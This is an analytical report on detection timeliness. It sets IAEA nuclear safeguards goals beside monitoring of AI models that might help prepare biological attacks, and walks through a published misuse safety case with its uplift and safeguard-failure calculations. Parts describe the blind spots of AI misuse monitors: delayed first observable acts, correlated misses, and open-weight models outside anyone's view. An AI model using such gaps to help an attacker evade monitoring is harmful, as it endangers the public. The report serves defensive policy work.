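# Matching monitoring latency to attack preparation time for AI-assisted biological threats

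## How nuclear safeguards set detection times

Since the late 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, has decided how often to inspect partly by estimating how long a secret weapons effort would take. The same reasoning might also guide the monitoring of AI models that could help someone prepare a biological attack. Monitoring latency (the time from the first act a monitor could observe to when someone recognises it as a concern) would have to be shorter than preparation time (the time from the start of work on an attack to when the attacker could carry it out), with enough time left for someone to act.

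The nuclear figures are public, as is the long debate about whether they are good enough. They depend on inspectors being able to weigh, count and seal a stock of material, which is not possible in biology.

Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting checks, cameras, seals and inspections. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme. Such a state may still run reactors and fuel plants, so the presence of plutonium or enriched uranium does not prove that it is building weapons. Inspectors therefore look for diversion, which is the removal of material from peaceful use to weapons or to unknown purposes.

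### The aim of timely detection

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1972 model for agreements under the treaty, sets inspectors the aim of "timely detection" when a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and of deterring states from trying "by the risk of early detection". The paragraph gives no number for either "timely" or "significant". According to the physicist Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, was given the job of supplying them. The panel decided that four things needed figures: how much material is significant, how soon is timely, how high the risk of detection should be, and how often inspectors may raise a false alarm. In 1977 it delivered its estimates as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency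 accepted them as such.

The IAEA conceded in a booklet from the early 1980s that physics and engineering alone could not determine such figures, which also depended on policy.

A significant quantity is, roughly, one bomb's worth: the approximate amount of material with which the IAEA cannot exclude the making of a nuclear explosive. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium, with an allowance for what a manufacturer would lose along the way. For low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power reactors, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The timing rules are mainly about a state that takes this much at a stroke, which inspectors call abrupt diversion. (A state that takes a little at a time over a year is a problem for the annual stock-take instead.)

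Conversion time is the estimated time needed to turn material of a given form into the metal parts of a weapon. A timeliness goal is the longest delay the inspectorate aims to allow between a diversion and its detection, and it largely determines how often inspectors visit. The panel proposed deriving the timeliness goal from the conversion time.

### Conversion times beside the goals

The same conversion times appear in the last two editions of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*: IAEA (2002), known as the 2001 edition, and IAEA (2022). The goals appear in the 2001 edition and in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a report by the Director General to the agency's governing board. The last column below is calculated by subtraction, counting a month as 30 days.

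| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | How long before the limit parts could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month | 20–23 days |
| Pure compounds and other unirradiated mixtures of the same materials | 1–3 weeks | One month | 9–23 days |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months | Up to 2 months |
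| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year | Up to 9 months |

In every row, the goal is at least as long as the conversion time. At best the two are equal, at the slow end of the ranges for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium. The gap is proportionally widest for metal. If a state diverted a significant quantity of metal and inspectors discovered the loss at the one-month limit, the state could have had finished weapon parts for about three weeks.

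That is the worst case, and the average case is only somewhat better. Suppose inspections are exactly 30 days apart and always reveal a missing quantity, and the diversion happens at a random time between two of them. The average wait for the next inspection is then 15 days, which is still longer than the conversion time, and inspectors arrive within ten days only a third of the time. Real inspections can also miss a loss. The IAEA's 2014 report lists target detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the material and the purpose of the check, with the higher values for material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. These targets are set separately from the timeliness goal, which governs how often inspectors visit.

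Remote monitoring and unannounced inspections narrow the gap without adding scheduled visits. By the end of 2013 the agency had 278 remote monitoring systems in 123 facilities, sending data from cameras and radiation detectors to headquarters. It also had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities, which keep a state from planning around inspection dates.

In the early 1980s booklet, the IAEA said it had set detection times "of the same order of magnitude" as conversion times, by which it meant a factor of one to three. The present goals all meet that standard only when compared with the slowest conversion time in each range. The goal is then 3 times the conversion time for metal, about 1.4 times for compounds, and equal to it for the other two categories. Compared with the fastest times, the goals for metal and compounds are about 4.3 times the conversion time, and the goal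 for low-enriched uranium is 4 times.

The agency's inspection goals were also shorter at the time: the same booklet gives two to three weeks for plutonium and high-enriched uranium, while later documents give one month. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, James Larrimore, a retired IAEA official who helped write the agency's inspection rules, recalls that the goals of the 1970s lasted 40 years with a single change, to the goal for spent fuel. The booklet's figures seem to conflict with this, but the two accounts may refer to different goals, since the booklet distinguishes detection goals (general guidelines) from inspection goals (what inspectors actually aim for at a plant).

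### What the conversion times assume

A conversion time of 7–10 days assumes that all the facilities for converting the material exist, and that the state has already tested its processes (for example, on dummy parts made of a substitute material) and built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The time is measured from diversion until the metal parts are finished. It excludes moving the material to the conversion plant, assembling the weapon, and anything after that.

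All of this shortens the estimate. A state with an untested process or an unfinished plant would need longer, possibly much longer, and even a fully prepared state would need some time beyond the 7–10 days before it had a usable device. The IAEA did not try to judge how prepared each state was. Its Safeguards Criteria, the uniform inspection rules it developed between 1988 and 1995, assume that nobody can rule out the necessary capability in any state. This is the cautious choice for planning, because underestimating the time leads to some unnecessary inspections, whereas overestimating it could mean getting no warning at all.

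The detection goals then offset part of that caution. For metal, inspectors who discover a diversion at the one-month limit will do so before the parts are finished only if the state needs more than three times the longest estimated time. Many states would need that long, but the assumptions are nearly accurate for a state that has prepared, which is the kind inspectors have most reason to worry about.

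The assumptions also exclude most of a weapons programme from conversion time. Building a conversion plant and testing its processes could take years, but this work is assumed to be complete. A monitor that could detect this work would have far more warning time than any figure in the table. The IAEA had little means of detecting it in the 1970s and 1980s, because its routine inspections covered the material and sites that states had declared.

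### Two meanings of "detection time"

The meaning of "detection time" has changed. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA defined it as "the maximum time that may elapse" between a diversion and its detection by safeguards, so it limited how long inspectors could take. The agency added that detection time "should correspond approximately" to conversion time, but could be longer in states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

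In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA now uses "detection time" for the estimated "time available" in which inspectors could detect any one step along an acquisition path, a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain a significant quantity of metal suitable for a weapon. The agency's example is the time from diversion to the end of the path. Detection time in this sense depends on the state's route, and inspectors have to work within it. Under the old definition, inspectors could meet a one-month detection time and still arrive after the parts were finished, whereas under the new one any detection after the detection time has run out is late.

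The safeguards concepts chapter of the 2022 edition drops the entry for timeliness goals and the three figures given in the corresponding chapter of the 2001 edition, but the agency has not abolished the goals. The entry on inspection frequency still ties the number of visits to the agency's "timeliness detection goals", and the entry on conversion time still links it to timely detection under the Safeguards Criteria. The Criteria remain the main basis for inspections wherever the agency has not written an approach for the individual state.

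### Cochran's criticism and the agency's reasons

Cochran, who worked on nuclear policy at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued against the goals at a London conference in October 2005. He accepted 7–10 days as a reasonable estimate of the conversion time for metal, but was puzzled that the agency had then chosen a goal of a month. He found that a month was also longer than any conservative estimate of the conversion time for compounds.

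His second objection is more damaging, because tightening the goals would not meet it. Even a detection time equal to the conversion time, Cochran wrote, is "far too short to allow time for diplomatic pressure" to stop a state from making a weapon. The agency's staff would need time to write a report for the board of governors, and the board would need time to take the matter to the UN Security Council. In the terms used here, the response time (from recognising a concern to an action that stops or limits the harm) has to fit into the same window as the detection:

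delay before detection + response time ≤ conversion time

With a conversion time of ten days and a delay of up to thirty, the condition fails even if the response takes no time. If inspectors came every seven days, making 52 visits a year instead of 12, the worst-case delay would leave three days for the response if conversion took ten days and none if it took seven.

Diplomatic responses take much longer than three days. By Larrimore's account of the Iranian case, the Director General reported Iran's failures to declare material and facilities in June 2003, the board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the Security Council passed its first resolutions on the matter in 2006. That dispute was over past concealment and new enrichment plants, with no significant quantity of metal known to be missing. Governments would presumably move faster if one were, but they would have to move about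 a hundred times faster to respond within ten days.

Cochran recommended setting each goal at the lower end of the conversion range. He did not think this would be enough, and his main conclusion was that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium, or run enrichment plants. If no workable schedule of checks can give warning in time, the remaining option is to prevent these states from having the material.

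The IAEA had set out its side two decades earlier in the same booklet. Its most concrete argument was that a plant handling nuclear material in bulk would produce nothing if it took a full inventory every seven to ten days. Each inventory means stopping production and cleaning out the equipment, which alone often takes longer than that. The agency considered four such shutdowns a year the practical maximum, and most operators objected to more than one or two. Between full inventories, inspectors relied on partial inventories, seals, cameras and, at some larger plants, a continuous presence. The safeguards agreements also require the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with doing the job.

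There is some evidence on how far the agency's resources stretched. Cochran stated that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept actual inspection frequencies below the goals. FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives figures from the IAEA's own report for 2000. Inspectors fully met the timeliness goals at 85 per cent of facilities holding material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation, and partly met them at another 7 per cent. So Cochran's statement was too sweeping for that year, though at roughly one such facility in seven even the one-month and three-month goals were more than the agency fully managed. (A missed goal is a missed check, and does not itself suggest that a state diverted anything.)

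The agency's second reason was that the goals are guidelines, "not rigid requirements". Short detection times are meant to catch abrupt diversion, which the agency considered unlikely. A state planning abrupt diversion would know that inspectors would discover it by the next inventory, and could instead leave the treaty legally on three months' notice.

Deterrence is the reason most relevant to Cochran's arithmetic. Discovering a diversion on day 30 is too late to stop a state that finished its weapon on day 10, but the prospect of discovery can still deter a government that expects to be exposed and punished. The IAEA wanted the risk of detection to be high enough that a state seeking nuclear weapons would prefer a route other than secret diversion, such as open withdrawal from the treaty, which would alert everyone.

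This is a reasonable defence of late detection, but it depends on the punishment. The agency acknowledged that detection "might not represent a meaningful risk" to a state that expected no effective sanctions. Collective sanctions had a poor record (the booklet cites those of the League of Nations against Italy in 1936 and the UN against Southern Rhodesia in 1968), and governments were very reluctant to commit to penalties in advance. The agency also concedes, in both editions of its glossary, that the strength of the deterrent is almost impossible to measure. Larrimore's view of the main purpose of safeguards is closer to Cochran's. He thinks inspectors should give the board "early warning" so that governments have time to act before a state produces a nuclear explosive.

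### From uniform goals to approaches for each state

The system's largest failure came to light in 1991, after the Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a clandestine nuclear weapons programme. The failure had little to do with whether the right interval was a week or a month, because the timeliness goals applied to declared material. Inspectors could have met every goal without learning what was happening at places Iraq had not declared.

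In response, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. This voluntary supplement gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state has one in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999.

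The broader conclusion allowed the agency to lengthen its timeliness goal for spent fuel at reactors in such states from three months to a year. Conversion still took one to three months, so by the table's arithmetic the change made it less likely that the agency would detect a diversion in time. According to Larrimore, the agency's justification was that it would probably detect secret preparations for extracting the plutonium. It could check the spent fuel less often because it expected to detect the programme at that earlier stage. Whether this trade is sound depends entirely on whether inspectors would notice the preparations.

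Since 2004 the agency has called the general version of this idea the state-level concept. For each state, analysts identify the technically plausible paths to weapon-usable material, rank the steps by priority, and set the frequency and intensity of checks accordingly. They consider six factors, including the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities, its type of agreement, and how well it cooperates. By August 2014 the agency was using these tailored approaches in 53 states and planned to extend them to others. In states without the broader conclusion, the uniform Criteria would remain the main basis for checks at declared facilities. In its 2014 report the IAEA described the change as a way to concentrate on objectives "instead of mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities".

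Tailoring makes it harder for anyone outside the agency to know whether inspectors are on time. The approaches are internal documents. FDD compared the agency's annual implementation reports and found that the 2000 report gave separate results for timeliness, the 2010 report no longer distinguished timeliness from quantity, and the 2015 report contained nothing on whether inspectors had met their goals. Under the old system, the goals were crude and uniform, but member states could count how often inspectors met them.

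It is harder to decide how often to look for undeclared activities. Larrimore raised this problem when the agency began listing timely detection of such activities as its first objective under the state-level concept. The advisory panel had a significant quantity and a table of conversion times to work from for declared material, but there was no agreed equivalent of either for undeclared work. Larrimore asked on what basis the agency could decide how often to review satellite images, open publications and environmental samples, and whether it had legal grounds for setting such goals at all. He proposed that the safeguards approach for each state should aim at early warning that the state is developing the capability to make a weapon, when there may be no missing material to find.

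## Applying detection times to AI-assisted biological threats

A government looking for a biological weapons programme, or an AI company looking for a customer planning an attack, has to judge what people are doing and why, because in biology there is normally no missing material to find. It still makes sense to ask whether a warning would come early enough to act on. The IAEA could quantify this because it had a fixed unit, declared stocks and its own inspectors, but nobody has these for biology.

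| | Nuclear safeguards | AI-assisted biological threats |
|---|---|---|
| What monitors count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | No agreed unit |
| When the clock starts | When a state diverts declared material | At the first act a monitor could observe, which may look like ordinary research |
| Who watches | The IAEA | AI developers, police, intelligence and health agencies, each with part of the information |
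| What raises an alarm | Missing material or a broken seal | A judgement about someone's purpose |
| Who responds | The IAEA's board, then the UN Security Council | A company, the police or governments, depending on the attacker |

### What biology lacks

A significant quantity is a useful threshold because plutonium does not reproduce. A state with too little for a bomb has to make or obtain the rest, and inspectors can watch the places where it might do so. Living material multiplies, so no fixed amount marks when a stock becomes dangerous, and a laboratory's holdings can change from month to month for ordinary reasons. In *Verifying the BWC*, a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Revill (2023) concludes that the material accounting used in the nuclear and chemical regimes is "not applicable" to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that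 bans these weapons, sets no numerical limit either. It forbids types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the legality of a stock depends on why the laboratory holds it.

Nuclear inspectors also start from a list of the material and facilities that states declare to the IAEA, which states update by reporting transfers and changes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty adds an outside check by barring members from supplying nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover it there, according to the IAEA. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange reports on relevant facilities and activities to build confidence, but many of the reports are incomplete or missing, and no inspector checks them against what is at the facilities.

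There is no inspectorate to do so. The Convention has a support unit of four people, and Revill puts the cost of that unit and all the Convention's meetings at about $2.1 million for 2023. By comparison, the IAEA had about $164 million for nuclear verification in 2022, out of a regular budget of $417 million.

More money would not settle what counts as an alarm. Eight missing kilograms of plutonium are a cause for concern whatever the plant's manager intended. In biology, much of the same equipment, material and knowledge serves both peaceful and hostile ends, and anyone running a weapons programme would have every reason to disguise it as legitimate research. The Netherlands remarked in 1992 that nobody should expect such a facility to be labelled with its purpose. Revill expects that evidence of a violation will often fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, leaving governments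 to make a political judgement. An AI company faces a similar problem with a customer's questions, most of which a student or a vaccine researcher might also ask.

AI adds a kind of evidence that nuclear inspectors never had. When someone uses a model on a company's servers, the company can keep a record of the request, possibly from when the person was still planning. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, conclude that biological risks increasingly resemble a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risks while remaining distinct from both. The AI part of the problem seems closer to cyber risk, because private companies hold much of the evidence.

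### Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have tried before to give the Convention a verification system. In the early 1990s an expert group known as VEREX examined 21 measures, from surveying publications to interviewing staff on site, and concluded that some could strengthen the treaty if states combined them. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the draft required states to declare facilities that could serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. It also provided for routine visits to those facilities and short-notice investigations at a member's request. Negotiators envisaged an organisation of about 250 people making about 100 visits and inspections a year.

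That is very infrequent by nuclear standards. Revill cites counts of 51 operating laboratories at the highest containment level, at least 57 more at the level just below, and at least 63 community laboratories. If inspectors divided 100 visits a year evenly among these 171 sites alone, each site would wait about 20 months between visits. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the counts are much more recent than the staffing plan. The negotiators wanted enough openness to make cheating harder to hide, and were not trying to beat a conversion time.

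The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001, and the negotiations stopped. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported that the United States could not support the text "even with changes".

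Some supporters of the protocol accepted much of the American case against it. One assessment, published by the Arms Control Association, predicted that the protocol would strengthen the norm against biological weapons and reduce accidental or misperceived violations, but would not give "robust protection against deliberate violation" and might even make distrustful states more suspicious of each other. The assessment called it an "uncomfortably close question" whether the text would do more good than harm, but supported it on the condition that members soon strengthened it.

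Another article from the Arms Control Association put more weight on the short-notice investigations, using the 1979 outbreak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union as its example. According to the article, a formal challenge at the time would have forced Moscow to defy the treaty openly by barring inspectors, which might have slowed the later growth of its weapons programme. This is plausible, but some government would have had to issue the challenge. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, and Revill found in 2023 that no member had used one.

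So the two sides disagreed less than the outcome suggests about how much deliberate cheating the protocol would catch. They disagreed mainly about whether more openness was worth its drawbacks if cheating couldn't be reliably detected. This is similar to the dispute over whether late nuclear detection still deters.

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. The group failed to complete its final report in December 2025, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) by CBW Events, a service that reports on the Geneva meetings. By August 2026 most delegations broadly supported the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. A compromise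 that month settled much of what future talks would cover. The United Nations transcript lists the topics as prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including quantities), and equipment and means of delivery.

Delegates finished the August session with 93.5 per cent of the text agreed formally or informally and five working days left, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, Tenth Session*. But members are not bound by the parts they have accepted if the whole text fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

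Success in the BWC Working Group would not produce inspectors either. Under an earlier version of its text, the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), members would create another working group to develop verification measures, which would normally report to the review conference due in 2032. The draft calls for methods that provide credible evidence "in a timely, effective and efficient fashion" but, like the 1972 nuclear model agreement, gives no number for "timely".

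AI became part of these talks in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more sceptical, after two decades of American opposition to verification. The American position in August 2026 fits the sceptical view better, though it does not rule out a voluntary system. Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a wider dispute over whether members need a traditional binding agreement with inspections or could each opt in to the mechanisms they accept.

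The Convention's obligations fall on states, whatever its members decide. When a private person asks an AI model for help with an attack, that is a matter for national law and the company that runs the model, so monitoring AI users cannot wait for a decision in Geneva.

### The condition for timely action

Conversion time, which starts at diversion, measures how long a state has left when inspectors could first notice something. The biological equivalent is therefore the part of preparation time that remains after the first observable act:

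monitoring latency + response time < preparation time − time before the first observable act

Recognition and response must fit within the time left after an attacker first does something a monitor could observe, which can be much shorter than the total preparation time. The following example uses arbitrary units and does not estimate any real attack. Suppose preparation takes 100 units and the attacker does nothing observable until unit 80. If recognition takes 10 units and the response takes 15, their total of 25 is well under 100, but only 20 units remain, so the response finishes 5 units too late. An attacker who needs only 40 units but does something observable at unit 5 is easier to stop, because 35 units remain and the response finishes with 10 to spare.

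For this reason, knowing how much AI shortens preparation is not enough to tell whether monitoring would be in time. Time saved before the first observable act leaves the margin unchanged, while time saved afterwards reduces it by the same amount. Asking the model for help may also be an observable act. In the 100-unit example, suppose that AI cuts preparation to 70 units, but the attacker makes a revealing request at unit 30. There are then 40 units left instead of 20, and the monitor that was 5 units late has 15 to spare. This works only if someone can see the request, and the developer of an open-weight model (one that people can download and run themselves) cannot.

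The other side of the inequality is easy to underestimate. A company might record every request as it arrives and still have a long monitoring latency, because the first observable act may look harmless until a later one puts it in context. A short response time can also be misleading, because closing an account within minutes may do nothing to limit the harm if the person already has what they wanted.

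### The arithmetic of periodic checks

Monitoring latency also varies from case to case, so an average can hide a lot. Suppose a monitor checks at intervals of T, and each check has a chance p of detecting the activity. If the activity starts at a random moment, the average wait for the first check is T/2. On average it takes 1/p checks to detect it, so the monitor needs a further 1/p − 1 intervals after the first check:

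average delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

When every check succeeds, p is 1 and the average delay is T/2, which is 15 days for the monthly nuclear inspections. If the checks are independent, the chance that n in a row fail is (1 − p)^n.

The table applies both formulas to the three detection probabilities that the IAEA lists as targets. The units are again arbitrary. Checks come every 10 units, and the monitor has 50 units to detect the activity (the time remaining minus the response time), enough for five checks.

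| Chance of detection at each check | Average delay | Share of cases that all five checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 6.1 units | 0.001 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 15 units | 3.1 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 45 units | 32.8 per cent |

In the bottom row, the average delay is shorter than the time available, yet the monitor still misses a third of cases. Other numbers give similar results. If p is one half or less and the time available equals the average delay, the monitor misses roughly 37 per cent of cases. Planners should therefore judge a monitor by the share of cases it would catch in the time available rather than by its average delay.

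Assuming that the checks are independent is also optimistic. Suppose the monitor always recognises the behaviour of a fifth of attackers and never recognises that of the rest. The first check still catches 20 per cent, but the next four add nothing, so 80 per cent get through instead of 33 per cent. The monitor's records would still look excellent, because the average delay of 5 units would cover only the cases it detected. Checking more often would not catch the others, but a different source of information might, which is one reason to take seriously the VEREX conclusion about combining measures.

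### Individuals, groups and states

The time left to stop an attack and the time a response takes both depend on who is preparing the attack. A person working alone may tell nobody, which leaves police and intelligence agencies with little to find. If that person uses a hosted model, the company hosting it may have the best evidence. The company can close the account, but only the authorities can search a home or make an arrest, so an effective response probably requires the company to contact them.

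Members of a group have to communicate, recruit and pay for things. This gives police and intelligence agencies more chances to notice them, and an investigation of one member can lead to the others.

State programmes have their own laboratories, staff and legal cover, and some states can build their own AI models. A company might see nothing of such a programme, or only what looks like ordinary research, and closing an account would hardly slow it. Governments can look for other signs. Revill's list includes unduly secretive facilities that publish no science, clandestine purchases of equipment, and repeated refusals to answer other members' questions, though he thinks most such signs are unlikely to settle the matter alone. Governments would then respond with diplomacy, sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, which can take years, as in the Iranian nuclear case.

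Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI safety work focuses too heavily on lone attackers and neglects groups and states. They also point out that companies hold data on suspicious users while governments hold classified intelligence, so neither has all the information. If recognising a plot requires both, monitoring latency includes the time it takes to combine them. Hersman and Nelson want partnerships in which security-cleared staff on both sides can share this information. They give no example of a plot exposed by pooling information, so it is hard to tell how much time these partnerships would save.

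They also want companies to watch for interest in other kinds of weapon, because someone exploring one may be rehearsing for a later biological attack. In the condition above, this would move the first observable act earlier and so lengthen the time remaining. It would probably also produce more false alarms, which would delay investigators in reaching real cases.

### Three views on where to put the effort

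People can accept the condition for timely action and still disagree about what to do. Some think companies and governments can detect misuse early enough to stop it, and should focus on recognising it sooner and responding faster while most people keep access to capable models. Others expect warnings to come too late too often. They would restrict the most dangerous capabilities in advance to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, much as Cochran wanted to keep weapon-usable material away from states without nuclear weapons. A third group expects some attackers to get past both measures and knows that natural outbreaks will happen anyway, so they would focus on detecting and containing disease whatever its origin.

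These views are partly compatible. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend misuse monitoring, access controls and a national system for detecting outbreaks, arguing that prevention alone will not eliminate the risk. But money and political attention are limited, so it still matters which of these measures takes priority.

Much of the disagreement is about two questions of fact. The first is how much time remains before an attack once the attacker does something observable, and how much AI shortens that time. The second is how quickly the companies and agencies that could see such an act recognise it and respond effectively. If there is plenty of time and they respond quickly, detecting misuse could provide most of the protection. If time is short or they respond slowly, the case for restricting access is stronger, except against attackers who can get the capability elsewhere. For those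 attackers, and for any who never do anything a monitor could observe, outbreak detection may provide the first warning.

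## The case for detecting misuse and responding in time

If a novice would need months of work with an AI model to cause mass harm, the company running the model could tolerate an occasional failure of its safeguards (here, the measures a developer takes against misuse). It would have to notice the failure within weeks and either repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. Few people would have had time to finish preparing an attack by then, and everyone else could have used the model freely in the meantime.

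In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a quantitative argument. The group included researchers from the AI safety organization Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one is for a hypothetical developer, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes it as one possible way to make such an argument. The safety case covers only models that the developer hosts, because nobody can fix an open-weight model's safeguards or withdraw the model once people have downloaded it.

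### What the developer has to show

The developer in the example has already found that its model, without safeguards, would give novices meaningful help. It therefore cannot argue that the model is too weak to matter. It has to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a limit, T. ("Expected" has its statistical sense here: the damage from a successful attack multiplied by how often one is likely to happen.)

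Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone working alone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of trying. They assume that nobody succeeds in less time, so shorter efforts add nothing to the estimated risk. They offer no evidence for the two-week figure.

The developer then releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T, and keeps updating the estimate while people use the model. If an estimate shows risk heading above T, the developer corrects the problem within a month, usually by repairing the safeguards, or in an extreme case by restricting access. Because a correction can take a month, the estimate has to cover at least the next month and allow for the safeguards suddenly failing. A developer that took longer to make corrections would need an estimate that covered a longer period.

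### The uplift model

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it. Clymer and colleagues express it as a difference in expected yearly harm and calculate it from the time people spend.

They begin with how long novices are willing to keep trying. Some give up soon after the two weeks and others persist much longer, so experts estimate a distribution, f(t), instead of a single figure. A success curve, p(t), gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it. Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of t gives the average chance of success per attempt. Multiplying that by the number of attempts a year, a, and by the damage from each success, D, gives the risk:

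R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the safeguarded model. The uplift is the second figure minus the first. Only the success curve differs between the two calculations. Experts have to judge what that curve looks like without a model, and they use tests of the model's capabilities, which could include uplift trials, to judge how the unsafeguarded model would change it.

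Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose a person makes Q requests per unit of time, so that r requests take r/Q with the unsafeguarded model. If the safeguards cost that person an extra E(r) over those requests, then:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

The person reaches the same chance of success, but later. If Q is 1 and the safeguards add 20 units of time over the first 20 requests, someone who would have had a 2 per cent chance after 20 units gets there after 40. Risk falls because some people will have given up by then. (In the paper E(r) is a random variable, since the delay differs from person to person, but a single value is enough to show the mechanism.)

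The table gives a complete example in which the safeguards double the time needed at every point. All the numbers are invented, and the units of time are arbitrary.

| Time before the person gives up | Share of attempts | Chance of success without a model | With the unsafeguarded model | With the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 40 units | 30% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
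| 80 units | 20% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Weighted average | | 1.1% | 7.4% | 2.45% |

With 10 attempts a year and 100 units of damage per success, the risk is 11 without a model, 74 with the unsafeguarded model and 24.5 with the safeguarded one. The uplift is 63 for the unsafeguarded model and 13.5 for the safeguarded one, so the safeguards remove almost four-fifths of the added risk just by slowing people down.

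The paper's formula for the risk without a model almost certainly contains a misprint. It uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded model where it should use the no-model curve. The paper defines a no-model curve but uses it in none of its formulas, and it describes the first step as estimating the risk if the developer does not deploy the model. In the example, the formula as printed would give an uplift of 24.5 − 74, or −49.5. Since safeguards only ever add delay, the uplift could never be above zero, and every model would pass.

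Clymer and colleagues write that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. At least two assumptions need this treatment, including the assumption that novices keep using the model however much of their time the safeguards waste. If the safeguards multiplied the time needed by eight, a person who persists for 80 units would have a 0.5 per cent chance of success with the model and a 4 per cent chance without it, so they would presumably ignore the model. A cautious developer would therefore never let the safeguarded curve fall below the no-model curve.

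The other is that the number of attempts is the same with and without the model. A capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise not have tried. If its release doubled the attempts in the example from 10 to 20 a year, the risk with safeguards would be 49 and the uplift 38, nearly three times the original figure. Work on cyberattacks gives some reason to worry. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models based on the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and all four factors contributed across the scenarios. The biological safety case assumes that AI changes only the chance of success.

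A developer could also use the formula to account for measures that make society more resilient. Clymer and colleagues point out that these measures lower the damage per success or the success curve itself.

### A complete failure of the safeguards

Clymer and colleagues simulated the use of a model many times, with attempts starting at random dates, to estimate how quickly a safeguard failure would lead to harm. At a chosen date the safeguards failed completely, and every novice effectively had the unsafeguarded model from then on. People who were partway through an attempt kept their progress and continued at the faster rate.

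In the table, someone who is 40 units into an attempt when the safeguards fail has a 2 per cent chance of success, the same as someone 20 units into an attempt with the unsafeguarded model. After 20 more units the chance is 8 per cent, which would have taken 40 more units if the safeguards had held. (The outline of the program in the paper's appendix seems to count the earlier 2 per cent twice, giving 10 per cent, which would overstate the risk.) Because people still need time to make progress, risk rises gradually to its new level after the safeguards fail.

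In the simulation that the authors report, three months passed between the failure and the point at which the yearly rate of risk exceeded T. They conclude that a one-month response was fast enough, even if nobody found a repair and the developer had to restrict access. This is a version of the condition for timely action, except that the developer is watching its own safeguards and not a person:

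monitoring latency + response time < time from the failure until risk exceeds T

A response of one month leaves two months for noticing the failure. The IAEA's goal for plutonium metal leaves no such margin.

Both figures in the simulation are illustrative, though. The three months come from example inputs, and the authors call the one month arbitrary, a stand-in for a real developer's conservative estimate of how long it would need to respond. They want developers to respond as fast as feasible and to rehearse before releasing the model.

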